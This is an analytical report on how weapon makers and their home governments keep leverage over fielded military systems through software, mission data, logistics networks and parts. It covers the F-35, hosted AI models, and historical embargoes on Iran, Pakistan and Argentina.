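# Vendor leverage over deployed military systems through software updates and support

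## What a weapon needs from its vendor after delivery

Vendor leverage over deployed military systems is the influence that the maker of a weapon or other military system (the vendor) keeps over its use after selling it to a state or armed force (the client). A modern fighter, satellite link or AI model needs software, data, parts or expert help throughout its service life, and much of this comes only from the vendor. If the vendor stops supplying it, a client that owns the system outright may still be unable to use it well, or eventually at all.

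Armed forces have always needed spare parts, but a client can stockpile them, and a good workshop with the drawings can copy many of them. Software that only its developer can change, and data that go out of date in months, are much harder to stockpile.

Sustainment is the military term for the maintenance, parts, software, data, training and technical help that keep a fielded system usable. The U.S. Code's *Life-cycle management and product support* uses a near equivalent, "product support", which it defines as "the package of support functions required to field and sustain" a system's readiness. The statute divides product support into twelve elements, including parts supply, technical data, training, support equipment and the upkeep of computer systems.

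Sustaining a weapon usually costs more than buying it. Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 stealth fighter for the United States and its allies. *F-35 Aircraft* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, put the lifetime cost of the American fleet at more than $1.7 trillion, including about $1.3 trillion to operate and sustain the aircraft. Contractors lead seven of the twelve elements of F-35 sustainment.

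### One aircraft, one year

An American F-35 runs on more than eight million lines of code. GAO found that Lockheed Martin and its subcontractors wrote all of it. They also maintain it, because the Pentagon has not acquired the source code, the human-readable text that programmers edit, which it would need to do the work itself. New versions of this operating software should arrive about once a year, but they often come late. The one meant for older jets was due in March 2023. According to *F-35 Lightning II*, from the annual report of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), the developers had planned three trial builds of it, had needed at least thirteen, and still had no release date at the end of September 2025. Older jets therefore kept flying that year on a version that first reached squadrons in May 2022.

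Mission data go out of date faster. These files describe the threats, targets and radar emitters of the region where the aircraft will fight. When the jet's sensors pick up a signal, the computer matches it against known characteristics in the file. The computer can also use the file to plot the route on which enemy radars are least likely to see the aircraft. Ground crew load the file from a portable hard drive before take-off, as Australia's then defence minister explained in The Diplomat's *Australia and UK Open F-35 Reprogramming Laboratory in US* (2020). Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF* describes how pilots review their recordings after landing and tell the file's makers how well it performed, which helps them make the next one. A specialist team takes about three months to produce a new file, though NAVAIR (2024), the US Navy's aviation command, reported that a team had finished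 one in six weeks so that a squadron would be ready in its theatre of operations.

The aircraft also needs paperwork, nearly all of it electronic. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) describes a central logistics system, ALIS, that supports maintenance, supply and mission planning; the Pentagon is replacing it with ODIN. Part of ALIS runs on servers at the squadron. Other parts run at national and programme-wide levels, some on contractor-owned equipment. DOT&E (2024) noted that the squadron's software works fully only while data pass between these levels.

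Every installed part has a record in ALIS, and the rules require a complete set before the squadron clears the jet to fly. Records sometimes go missing or arrive corrupted. Users at one base counted up to 400 such problems a week during six months of 2019, according to GAO findings reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *F-35's ALIS software updates, indecision, culture clash* (2020). When a record is missing or corrupted, ALIS signals that the aircraft should not fly, even if the mechanics know the part is sound. GAO told Congress that squadron leaders have sometimes flown such jets anyway. No physical lock therefore enforces the rule, and a commander can override it at some risk.

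F-35 spare parts come from a single worldwide pool that the American services share with allied air forces. GAO reported in 2019 that Lockheed Martin manages the pool as prime contractor. In the year to June 2022, American bases filled about three quarters of their parts requests from their own stock and had to order the rest from elsewhere. The US government owns the parts in the pool until they are fitted to an aircraft, but GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the Pentagon has no full record of how many it has bought or where they all are.

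When something breaks, the mechanics need instructions and part numbers, and their service needs the legal right to use them. For many F-35 components, the manufacturer controls that information. If the squadron's manuals don't cover a repair, the mechanics can send the contractor a question, but some told GAO that an answer takes up to 60 days (*Weapon System Sustainment*, 2025). They can also ask a field service representative, an engineer or technician whom the contractor sends to work alongside the squadron. The squadron needs ground support equipment as well. One squadron that deployed at short notice needed 13 large transport aircraft to carry this equipment for 12 fighters. Most of it is proprietary too, so its manufacturers do most of the repairs.

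If all these deliveries stopped at once, the jet could still fly. The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025) compares it to a smartphone that no longer gets updates, which still makes calls but can do less over time. Mission data would be out of date within months if the enemy changed its radars. Parts would run out one by one, and sooner if the squadron flew harder.

Shortages of parts and repair capacity reduce aircraft availability even when the customer and vendor are not in dispute. According to GAO, American F-35s were fit for at least one of their missions only 44 percent of the time in fiscal year 2025. The programme office attributed much of this to years of buying new aircraft ahead of spares and repair shops. A deliberate cut-off would therefore affect a fleet that already has little spare capacity.

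### An AI model in a headquarters

A headquarters can also use AI to sort reports, compare courses of action and draft orders. Such use is past the trial stage. Anthropic, an American company, develops the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026; the Pentagon has used that name since 2025) that US defence and intelligence agencies use the models for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, partly on classified networks. This report calls a vendor whose product is an AI model a developer.

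The developer produces a set of files containing numbers, called the model weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights billions of times until the model predicts its training text well. Further training shapes how the model answers, including which requests it refuses. These trained refusals are part of the weights, so they remain whichever computer runs the model.

Running a finished model is called inference. When an officer types a question, the software cuts the text into short pieces, turns each into numbers and multiplies these by the model's weights, layer by layer. The result is a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This takes specialised chips with a lot of fast memory. A model with 500 billion weights, at one byte each, fills 500 gigabytes, which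 usually means spreading it over several chips. Answering questions does not change the weights, so the model keeps nothing from an exchange unless someone trains it again or stores the exchange for it, and it does not wear out with years of use.

Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can therefore run the model, even if the developer is no longer willing to help. Many clients have no copy. They commonly rely on cloud hosting, in which a company rents out computing in its large data centres by the hour or by the request. With hosted inference, the developer or its cloud partner runs the model on these machines, and the client sends questions over a network and gets answers back. The client has bought only access, so "delivery" means little more than a working connection and a password, whereas an F-35 squadron has the aircraft in its hangar.

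Armed forces keep some of their most sensitive work on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks. Data enters or leaves only when the operator moves it, for instance on a disk that someone has checked and carried across. A developer therefore cannot change or switch off a model on such a network remotely. But a company may still run the computers inside the network. A cloud company can build an air-gapped data centre for a government and operate it with its own security-cleared staff.

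Over a year, the headquarters would need computing every day, from its own machines or someone else's. The developer would probably also offer it new versions of the model, perhaps several. A new version is usually a new set of weights that completely replaces the old one, and the staff have to test it because instructions that worked on the old model may work less well on the new one. On a hosted service, the developer can also retire the old version, and the client then has to switch, whether or not it wants to.

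Someone must also monitor the system for outages, wrong answers, intrusions and misuse. A developer that hosts the model may be able to do this directly, depending on what the contract lets it see. If the model runs on an air-gapped network, the developer learns only what the client passes on. The system also needs engineers to connect the model to the client's databases, set its permissions and diagnose its failures. They may work for the developer or for an integrator, a company that builds another company's model into a military system and maintains the result.

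The model's nearest equivalent to mission data is the current reports and maps it needs to give a useful answer about today's battle. These come largely from the client's own files, which puts the client in a stronger position than the fighter's operator. But a client may want the vendor's staff even to help it leave. Amodei promised that if the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, the company would help it move to another provider without disrupting operations. That offer would have little value if changing models were easy.

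### Vendor, client and home government

The third party is the home government, whose laws and orders bind the vendor. People often treat the two as one and talk about what "the Americans" could do to a European air force, which hides who would have to make the decision.

The US government sets some of the limits on support for the F-35. Allied countries pay the whole cost of the US Air Force unit that helps them make and test their mission data files. Yet American policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States, and American security rules reserve certain tasks for US citizens, according to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC*. Lockheed Martin did not write those rules and could not waive them. The Pentagon also made the 2019 decision to remove Turkey from the programme, after Turkey chose to buy Russian radar systems.

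Vendors keep leverage even when the client is their own government, as it is for an American squadron. The United States can forbid Lockheed Martin to export a fighter, but it has still not obtained the source code for its own. In AI, the government and a vendor have clashed openly. Amodei wrote his statement to refuse contract terms that the Pentagon, as a client, had demanded of a company subject to American law.

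A vendor and its government have different reasons to cut a client off, and the client has different defences against each. A vendor that stops supplying loses revenue and frightens its other customers. Its government may accept those losses for the sake of foreign policy, since they fall mostly on the company. A contract with heavy penalties gives the client some protection against a vendor that raises its prices or loses interest, but much less against an export ban, which the vendor must obey whatever it has signed. Spare parts the client has stockpiled, or model weights on its own computers, help somewhat in either case.

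A military system may depend on several vendors. Pratt & Whitney builds the F-35's engine and maintains it separately from Lockheed Martin's work on the rest of the aircraft. An AI model used at a headquarters may depend on a developer that trained the weights, a cloud company that runs them and an integrator that keeps the system connected. Each company can stop its own part of the work, and they may answer to different home governments.

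## What dependence, leverage and control mean

A company that can stop its part of the work can hurt the client, but it may not be able to win concessions by doing so. Public arguments about foreign weapons tend to treat these two abilities as the same, and often add a rumour about a hidden off switch.

A client depends on a vendor to the extent that the client's forces would lose capability if the vendor stopped providing goods and services, even after the client had tried every alternative, such as stocks, other suppliers and its own workshops. Dependence varies with the length of time considered. An air force with two years' worth of tyres in store does not depend on the tyre maker in a three-month war, though it may over a decade.

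Leverage is the ability to use that dependence to influence the client's decisions. A vendor or its home government has leverage when threatening to withhold supplies, or offering to resume them, would change the client's mind. The client must fear the loss more than it values what it would have to give up, and it must believe that the other side would carry out the threat.

Control concerns what the client's forces can do, whatever their government decides. Negative control is the power to stop, slow or restrict them. It works without anyone's consent, because a force that has received no missiles cannot fire any. Positive control is the power to make a force do something. A supplier could get it through leverage, by pressing the client's government into giving the order, or by tampering with the systems directly, for instance by putting false targets into a planning system. Refusing spare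 parts gives a supplier only negative control, because it can ground a squadron but cannot make it bomb a target the supplier has chosen.

A kill switch is a device or code that lets someone disable a system remotely and immediately. It would give a vendor very fast negative control, but a vendor can have plenty of negative control without one by being the only source of something the client uses up. A vendor with a kill switch might still have little leverage if using it once would end its export business.

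### What a vendor can do without a switch

The most obvious measure a vendor can take is to deny supply by stopping shipments of parts, ending a service or withdrawing its technicians. Everyone notices, and the client immediately starts looking for substitutes.

A vendor can degrade what it supplies by sending an older software version, holding back the best munition or answering only the simple questions. It can also deliberately delay, which looks to the client much like ordinary inefficiency. When a contractor is slow to answer, American F-35 mechanics have little reason to suspect malice, but a foreign air force whose government is in a dispute with the United States would find it hard to rule out.

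A vendor that handles repair requests and parts orders can observe the client's forces without taking anything away from the client. It learns how many aircraft work and which units are busy. It can pass this information to its home government, which can pass it on to others, including the client's enemy.

Finally, a vendor or its government can make continued supply conditional on the client agreeing not to resell the weapon, to use it only in agreed areas and to allow inspections. The supplier may never need to cut off supply, because the client plans its operations around these terms.

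### Where leverage comes from

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out the basic theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that trade strengthens a state by bringing in goods, some of them useful in war, and by making its trading partners afraid of losing the trade, which gives power to the state that can interrupt it. That power depends on what the partner gains from the trade, how long and painful it would be to replace, and how many people in the partner country live off it and will lobby to keep it. Hirschman's main case was German trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. By 1938 Germany was buying more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for only a percent or two of German trade. Ending the trade would have ruined many Bulgarians but hardly troubled Germany. Economists have recently returned to the book. *National Power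 and the Structure of Foreign Trade and the New Geoeconomics* (Debaere, 2025) presents it to business students as a way to think about current American policy.

Hirschman's theory covers trade in general. For a single contract, the useful idea is what economists call hold-up, in which one side exploits the other's earlier commitment. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains it with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying off its purchase costs another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. The only other publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can find a pretext to cut the payment to a little over $3,500, and the owner is still better off accepting.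 The publisher gains almost $2,000 a day only because moving the press is expensive.

The press owner can do the same to the publisher if the publisher has no other press available. Klein and colleagues note that a threat to remove the press is credible even though it breaks the contract, because a daily newspaper would suffer heavy losses long before a court could rule. They cite the American company Westinghouse, which cancelled contracts to supply uranium and was still in litigation nearly three years later. Oliver Williamson, whose work they draw on, had called this danger "ex post small numbers opportunism". Many firms may compete for a contract, but once one has won it and both sides have invested, hardly any other firm can replace the winner.

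Klein and colleagues observe in a footnote that newspapers generally own their presses, whereas book publishers generally do not. A book can wait a few weeks, and a press anywhere in the country can print it. A state at peace is in roughly the book publisher's position. When war comes, it suddenly depends on timely supply, as a newspaper does, but still has the supply contracts it signed in peacetime.

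The defences in this literature are owning the asset, keeping standby capacity, holding larger stocks, or relying on the supplier's fear of losing future business. Grossman and Oliver Hart define owning an asset as having bought all the rights over it that a contract does not list. By that definition, an air force that has bought a jet without its source code owns only part of it, because the vendor still decides what happens to the software in any situation the contract does not cover.

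Hirschman and the contract theorists deal mostly with two parties. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) look at networks, such as the systems that carry bank messages or internet traffic. These tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer prefers to join where most others already are. Leaving a hub puts a member at a disadvantage unless everyone else leaves too. A state with authority over a hub can observe what passes through it or shut others out. Farrell and Newman call the first power the panopticon effect and the second the chokepoint effect.

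In this account, the power lies with the state whose law binds the hub, and the company that runs the hub may not want to use it. The state also needs suitable domestic institutions. The United States and its allies could force SWIFT, the bank messaging service, both to hand over data and to cut off a country's banks. Washington could also make American internet companies hand over data, but it had no legal means to order them to drop another country from the network. Arms exports resemble banking in this respect, because American companies need a government licence to ship military parts abroad and Washington can stop a delivery by refusing the licence.

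Farrell and Newman argue against a more hopeful school, whose best-known members are Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. It holds that dependence is usually mutual, so a state that cuts others off also hurts itself. This is often true of weapons before delivery. Smithsonian magazine's *Persian Cats* reports that Iran's order for F-14 fighters in the 1970s is said to have saved the programme, which the US Congress had stopped funding. But once the customer has paid and the aircraft have arrived, the maker depends much less on the customer, who still needs its help every week.

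### How fast, and at what price

How much a cut-off matters depends first on speed. A deliberately crude model, offered only as an illustration, assumes that a system loses the same fraction of its remaining capability every day after supply stops. After *t* days it has exp(−*t*/*d*) of what it had at the start. The decay time *d* is the number of days it takes to fall to about 37 percent. Averaged over a war of *T* days that begins with the cut-off, capability is

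(*d*/*T*) × (1 − exp(−*T*/*d*)).

For a war of 90 days this gives:

| Decay time | Capability left on day 30 | Capability left on day 90 | Average over the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | almost none | almost none | 1% |
| 30 days | 37% | 5% | 32% |
| 1 year | 92% | 78% | 89% |

A supplier of something with a one-day decay time can put a client's system out of action for the war by refusing to supply it. If the decay time is one year, the same refusal reduces the client's capability by about a tenth on average, and the war may end before the commanders notice much effect.

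The result depends greatly on when the supplier stops and on what the user has in stock. If the supplier stops six months before the fighting starts, the system with a one-year decay time averages about 54 percent instead of 89 percent. A stock that keeps everything running normally for 60 days raises the average for the system with a 30-day decay time from 32 percent to 88 percent. Real systems do not decline along a smooth curve, and people who lose a supplier improvise, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing orders of magnitude.

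The second condition for leverage is that the vendor gains more than it loses by withholding updates or support. The vendor loses business and may have to pay damages, and a government that withholds support may also weaken an ally. If these losses exceed anything the vendor could gain, a sensible client will not believe the threat, however dependent it is. Even a believable threat fails if the client would rather lose the weapon than do what the vendor wants.

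### Iran's F-14s after 1979

Iran was the only foreign buyer of the F-14 Tomcat, an American interceptor that carried the long-range Phoenix missile. Iran had received 79 of them when revolutionaries overthrew the Shah in 1979. The American technicians left, and after Iranian militants took US embassy staff hostage that November, the United States froze deliveries of parts. According to The Press's *Iran forces crippled by embargo on spares* (1980), the manufacturers of Iran's British air-defence missiles also withheld parts and maintenance, in line with the American-inspired boycott.

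The CIA memorandum *Iran* (May 1980) described ground crews stripping some F-14s to repair others and predicted that few if any would be airworthy after the end of the year. Iraq invaded in September, and within days Iran had about a dozen F-14s patrolling along the border.

Estimates of how many aircraft remained operational differ. The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats* takes its figures from the CIA's *Iran's Air Force* (1984), which put readiness at 40 percent, or about 30 aircraft, in September 1980, and at 10 to 15 of 70 aircraft four years later. The CIA's *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* gave 14 to 20 for the end of 1983. Smithsonian magazine, relying heavily on interviews with Iranian pilots, reported that Iran tried to keep about 60 in service at first, then managed 40 by 1984 and 25 by 1986.

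The two sets of figures are far apart, but they imply similar rates of decline. The CIA's figures give a decay time of about four and a half years, and Smithsonian's about seven. Both include aircraft lost in combat and accidents, so the embargo alone shrank the fleet more slowly than these rates suggest. The embargo mattered because the war lasted eight years. In a 90-day war, a fleet cut off at the start would average 97 percent of its initial strength, even with a decay time of four and a half years.

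The steepest fall probably came before the war, between the revolution and September 1980, and the lack of parts was only one cause. The new government had purged its pilots and nearly stopped training. Fewer than 100 men had learned to fly the F-14 before the revolution, and only three had finished the full combat course. Smithsonian magazine attributes the later decline more to a shortage of qualified maintenance staff than to a lack of parts. The embargo may still be partly to blame, since the departing Americans had done some of the maintenance and, by one pilot's account, many Iranian technicians left with them.

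Iran managed by stripping grounded aircraft for parts, buying on the black market and flying as little as it could. In the same article, a pilot claims that departing American technicians sabotaged 16 Phoenix missiles, which Iran later repaired with parts stolen from the US Navy. By 1986 Iran had to suspend use of the Phoenix because it had run out of a small component, the thermal batteries that power the missile in flight. The aircraft lasted much longer. Tom Cooper, a historian of the fleet, thought that ten were still operational in early 2026, before Israeli air strikes destroyed several at Isfahan. If the fleet had kept shrinking as it did in the early 1980s, the last aircraft would have stopped flying before 2000, so Iran's mechanics clearly got better at doing without the manufacturer.

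The US government held the leverage over Iran's F-14s. The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force* says that Iran asked Grumman, the manufacturer, for parts in 1981, and the US government refused permission. Washington had already tried to trade parts for the American hostages in Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Offering Arms for Hostages*, an insider's account, says that in October 1980 President Carter approved a message offering $150 million in aircraft parts and other equipment that Iran had ordered under the Shah, if the hostages came home safely. Iran was three weeks into a war and short of parts, but it never acknowledged the offer. Time's *Hope for the Hostages* described a similar proposal, for about $100 million of "nonlethal" goods. The hostages went home in January 1981 under a settlement that mainly concerned Iran's frozen money. In 1985 and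 1986, the Reagan administration secretly sold Iran missiles and missile parts in the hope of freeing other Americans, held in Lebanon. A few were released, but kidnappers seized more.

### Pakistan's F-16s after 1990

Pakistan received 40 American F-16 fighters between 1983 and 1987, while it was helping the United States arm the Afghan resistance against the Soviet Union. In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler amendment, which banned military aid and government arms sales to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that the country had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush certified this every year until 1989, despite growing evidence of a weapons programme. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and in October 1990 Bush declined to certify.

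Pakistan's dependence on American parts had hardly changed between those two years, but cutting them off had become less harmful to Washington's own interests. The harm would have been very great while the supply route to the Afghan resistance ran through Pakistan.

The cut-off stopped official support for Pakistan's existing fleet and blocked delivery of further F-16s. The manufacturer had already built 28 of these, and they went into storage in the Arizona desert although Pakistan had paid for them. Washington did not agree to compensate Pakistan until 1998, mostly in cash and partly in wheat and other goods. For a time, the State Department continued to license companies to sell Pakistan some spare parts for the older aircraft because it interpreted the law as covering only government sales. This angered several senators.

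There is no reliable public record of how many of Pakistan's 40 F-16s could fly each year, so nobody can calculate a decay time as for Iran. The fleet shrank through accidents, and the air force rationed flying to make parts last. Pakistani accounts say commanders cut back F-16 patrols to save parts during the 1999 fighting with India around Kargil. The fleet was still in service nine years after the cut-off, but it could not sustain as many flights as a longer war would have needed.

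Pakistan bought Chinese fighters and second-hand French Mirages, which it overhauled in its own workshops. It also worked with China to develop the JF-17, a new fighter that first flew in 2003 and has a Russian engine. Replacing one supplier took well over a decade and left the air force relying on two others.

The nuclear programme went ahead, and Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998. Its leaders regarded the bomb as their protection against India, which mattered more to them than a few squadrons of fighters. After the attacks of September 2001, Washington needed Pakistan for another war in Afghanistan and waived the sanctions. In 2006 it agreed to sell Pakistan new F-16s, on the condition that American personnel would monitor the security of the aircraft on their base and that Pakistan would get American approval before flying them outside its own airspace. Those terms let Washington observe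 the aircraft and gave it some negative control over them while it kept supplying parts.

### Argentina's Exocets in 1982

Argentina had ordered 14 Super Étendard strike aircraft and a similar number of air-launched Exocet anti-ship missiles from France. When it invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, it had received five of each. France stopped further deliveries within days and kept back the specialists who were due to finish connecting the missile to the aircraft. Argentine naval technicians completed the job themselves in a few weeks. They kept one of the five aircraft grounded for parts.

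On 4 May two Argentine aircraft each fired an Exocet missile, one of which fatally damaged the destroyer HMS Sheffield. On 25 May another pair of missiles destroyed the Atlantic Conveyor, a supply ship carrying most of the heavy helicopters the British army had counted on. On 30 May, with two weeks of the war left, Argentina fired its fifth and last air-launched Exocet, which hit nothing.

Argentina's missiles worked as well after the embargo as before, until they ran out. Argentine buyers searched the world's arms markets for more, while British intelligence worked to obstruct them. France also held up missiles that Peru had ordered, because Britain expected Peru to pass them on to Argentina. Argentine engineers then took ship-launched Exocets off a destroyer, built a launcher on a trailer and fired from the shore near Port Stanley, hitting HMS Glamorgan on 12 June.

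The embargo also had gaps on the French side. A small French technical team, which had come to Argentina before the war to help bring the aircraft into service, stayed at its base. Team members told the BBC thirty years later that their checks had found faults in some missile launchers. Meanwhile, the French government gave Britain technical information about the missile and let British pilots practise against French aircraft. A supplier may thus use its knowledge of a weapon to help a client's enemy in the very war for which the client bought it.

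Argentina left the islands because it lost the ground battle and surrendered on 14 June. The embargo failed as leverage, but it worked rather well as negative control. Britain had lost two ships to four missiles, and nine more might have hit one of its two aircraft carriers, without which the campaign could hardly have continued. France gave up little, since it pleased an important ally and resumed deliveries to Argentina within months of the ceasefire.

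### What carries over to newer weapons

None of the three governments gave way, but these cases probably make supplier leverage look weaker than it is, because supplies actually stopped in all of them. When a client gives in to a quiet warning, supplies continue and historians have little evidence to find. The cases are better evidence of what happens after a threat fails: the client's force weakens over years or when its stock runs out, its mechanics improvise, and its government carries on.

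The political side of this should hold for newer weapons. In each case a government ordered the manufacturer to stop, and the manufacturer obeyed despite losing some sales. The client's resistance depended on what it would have had to give up, and a government wouldn't value hostages or nuclear weapons less because its fighters run on more software.

The technical lessons of Iran's F-14s apply less well to software. Iran could take a pump from one F-14 and fit it to another, but software faults can't be fixed this way because every aircraft in a fleet usually runs the same version. However, software loses value only as enemies, threats and connected systems change. Without vendor support, different parts of an F-35 would therefore decline at different rates, and a frozen AI model would follow another pattern.

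None of the three cases involves anything like a hosted service. Iran held aircraft, parts and missiles, and Argentina had five missiles in its own stocks. A client of a hosted service has no stock, and its decay time may be only minutes.

The way a supplier observes a client's fleet has also changed. The United States photographed Iran's airfields from space to find out how many F-14s Iran had left. The Space Review reports that one satellite pass over Isfahan in January 1984 showed eleven aircraft in the open, but the images could not show how many more were inside the shelters. A modern logistics system that shares maintenance records with the manufacturer would let it count every aircraft until the client disconnected the system.

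## Mission data and logistics software in the F-35

The F-35's logistics software gives Lockheed Martin and the Pentagon information about allied fleets, and foreign squadrons depend on it to order parts and receive new software. After Washington abruptly suspended military aid to Ukraine and intelligence sharing in March 2025, newspapers across Europe began asking whether it could also disable allied F-35s. The answer depends on what the ground software does, who makes the jet's mission data, and how long a squadron could operate without either.

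### From the flight line to Fort Worth

A Lockheed Martin manager explained in Defense News' *Could connectivity failure ground F-35?* (2016) that squadron servers in the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) exchange data with their country's single national server, and that the national servers exchange data with one global server. The global server receives parts orders from the whole fleet, and analysts use the data to see which components are unreliable. The traffic runs over encrypted military networks. The global server is at a Lockheed Martin site in Fort Worth, Texas, where military testers probed its defences against hackers in 2023, according to DOT&E.

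Suppose a jet lands with a faulty pump. The squadron's server processes the data the aircraft recorded in flight, identifies the fault and updates the remaining safe life of critical parts, especially in the engine. A mechanic opens the job on a rugged laptop, which holds the jet's maintenance records and can read a few things directly from the aircraft, such as the oil level. If the squadron has no spare pump, it orders one through ALIS. Once the pump and its electronic record arrive, the mechanic fits it and logs the work. Mechanics could hardly judge by eye how visible the aircraft has become to radar, so ALIS estimates this from their records of damage and repairs to its skin.

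Pilots plan each flight with software that Lockheed Martin also develops. They set the route, targets, weapons and radio settings and enter the known threats, according to *ВМС на САЩ ще преработят изцяло планирането на мисиите на F-35* from the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg. The package, including the mission data file, goes to the jet through the logistics system, and the recordings come back the same way after landing. The logistics system also delivers new versions of the aircraft's own software.

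All of this happens on the ground. The Aviationist points out that neither ALIS nor its successor connects to the jet's flight controls. Shutting down the network would therefore not affect an aircraft in flight.

### The slow change to ODIN

The Pentagon began replacing ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN) in January 2020. By January 2022, the F-35 Joint Program Office (JPO), the Pentagon body that runs the programme for the United States and its partners, had installed the first 14 sets of new squadron computers. The new software was due in 2023, but Defense Daily's *Start of F-35 ODIN Software Fielding to Squadrons Delayed Until 2025* reported a two-year delay. In early 2024 the new computers were still running the old ALIS programs, though faster. Engineers still had to repackage those programs into containers, units that they can update one at a time, as a first step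 towards new software.

In March 2026 DOT&E still described ALIS as the system that tracks maintenance, and it urged the programme to confirm its security fixes in ALIS before moving the software to ODIN. Harris reports in *Major F-35 milestone reached with 104th Fighter Wing and Lockheed Martin* that when an air wing in Massachusetts received its first F-35 equipment that May, a Lockheed Martin engineer came to train its airmen on ALIS. GAO has used the names inconsistently. In one 2026 note it treated ODIN as the new name for ALIS, while in another it said the Pentagon would change the name only once the upgrade was complete. So far as public documents show, squadrons in 2026 had newer computers but still did their daily work in the old software.

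Allies would still depend on the network after the change to ODIN was complete. ODIN keeps the same three levels, though their functions differ. Defense Daily calls it government-owned, so it may shift some power from Lockheed Martin to the Pentagon, but it would not help allied squadrons.

Mission planning is developing separately and becoming more centralised. In June 2026 the JPO announced plans for a "Country Kit", a centrally managed planning system that would replace the kits partners now keep in their squadrons, according to SamSearch (2026) and Govly, which republish American procurement notices. The JPO intends to buy the system from Lockheed Martin without competition because the software is proprietary. If each country manages its own kit, the change mostly moves work from squadrons to a national headquarters, but if the JPO manages them all, partners will lose a tool they could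 have kept using on their own after a cut-off.

### How long a squadron can fly disconnected

A Lockheed Martin manager told Defense News that a squadron can work independently and store its data for about 30 days, the usual figure, before it has to reconnect to its national server. Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, who then ran the programme, said the jets could fly for at least 30 days without ALIS because none of its functions is absolutely critical to combat. Fortune's *F-35 glitches could ground fleet* (2016) contrasts his claim with GAO's concern that all American data passed through one national hub and one global server, with no backup for either.

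The manager's 30-day figure is how long a squadron can go without synchronising with its own country's server. The squadron could probably still synchronise after an American cut-off, which would instead break the link between the national server and Fort Worth. Neither official said how long the jets could operate without that link, or that they would stop on day 31, and the allied government would have strong reasons to extend any limit.

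A test in August 2023 provides better but still limited evidence. An American unit switched off its squadron server and operated four F-35s for six flying days using only the mechanics' laptops. It then needed three more flying days to reconcile the records. The unit had time to prepare because it knew the date in advance, and the testers disconnected only the unclassified server. Mechanics found Lockheed Martin's instructions for working offline useful but incomplete. DOT&E wanted further tests under worse conditions.

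The unit had lost even its own server, which an ally that was cut off would keep. But the outage lasted about a week, and the unit had normal supplies before and after it. A wing commander in Alaska, quoted in Defense Daily's *U.S. Air Force F-35 Wing Commander Makes Pitch for Help from Industry*, still listed reliability during disconnected operations among the problems his unit was working on.

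Over time, the squadron would lose track of the condition of its aircraft. Mechanics can record flying hours and repairs by hand, but without the software they would find it harder to tell how much life an engine part has left. A commander would probably ground a jet over that uncertainty in peacetime, but might well fly it in a war for national survival.

### How a mission data file gets made

All the allied files come from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The F-35 Partner Support Complex was in charge until May 2026, when the US Air Force closed it and gave its work to the new 337th Electronic Warfare Squadron (DVIDS, *350 SWW activates 337 EWS, Inactivates F-35 PSC*, 2026).

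The complex had three laboratories. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 Partner Support Complex* lists 40 British, 20 Australian and 30 American staff in the laboratory that serves Australia, Canada and Britain. The Norwegian and Italian laboratory had 8 Italians, 7 Norwegians and 35 Americans. Every other foreign customer relied on the third, which had 40 Americans. Mid Bay News' *Why Eglin's New Warfare Squadron Matters Worldwide* (2026) reports that some countries have their own people in the process, while others receive a finished product.

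Work on a mission data file begins with intelligence about which radars, missiles, ships and aircraft are in a region and what signals they emit. Programmers turn this into a description of each emitter, and they have to find details that distinguish radars that closely resemble each other. They then test the file on a hardware-in-the-loop rig, which feeds simulated signals to real aircraft electronics. If the rig misidentifies a missile battery as a civilian radar, the programmers correct the file and test it again. Once the file passes, the squadron can load it.

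Much of this work is skilled labour. The commander of the wing that oversees the Eglin unit went to a trade show to look for software that would automate some of it, but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that nothing had convinced him yet (*Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*).

Allies have learned to do some of the mission data work themselves. When the complex opened in 2016, its director said the partners had "no indigenous capability to create mission data for the F-35", according to Air Force Reserve Command. By 2022 Italy had completed a file on its own, according to Aronson, although it did so inside the American complex. The British and Australian staff, who make up two thirds of their laboratory's workforce, could presumably do much of the work at home. But they would not have the test rig, and an untested file could lead a pilot to fire on friendly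 forces. It is not publicly known whether the jet would accept a file made outside the American system.

Britain saw the problem early and asked for its own laboratory. Bill Sweetman, an aerospace journalist and former industry executive, has written that Britain renewed the request in 2006 and that the United States finally refused it in 2009. He writes that the Americans judged that committed partners would assume the United States would always act in good faith.

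### What an old file costs the pilot

An old mission data file still works against anything that has not changed. If an enemy fields a new radar or changes an old one's signal pattern, the jet's sensors still detect the signal, but the computer finds no match or a wrong one. The pilot then sees an unidentified emitter or, in the worst case, a missile radar labeled as harmless. The file also helps the jet's systems tell friend from foe.

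Sensor fusion also worsens. In this process, the software combines what the radar, cameras and radio receivers detect into a single picture that shows the pilot one symbol for each object. Sweetman stresses that the file supplies the known characteristics that let the jet identify a target while giving off very few signals itself. If the jet can't match a target to the file, the pilot can use the radar more or fly closer, but either makes the F-35 easier to find.

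The same goes for the jet's low-detection route, the "blue line", which the planning system draws using data on the range of enemy radars and the jet's own stealth. If a radar can now detect aircraft at a longer range than the file lists, the line may run through its coverage. When a client's own intelligence finds that a missile battery has moved, its planners can presumably enter the new position themselves before the next flight, but they would need a new file if the battery's radar had started behaving differently.

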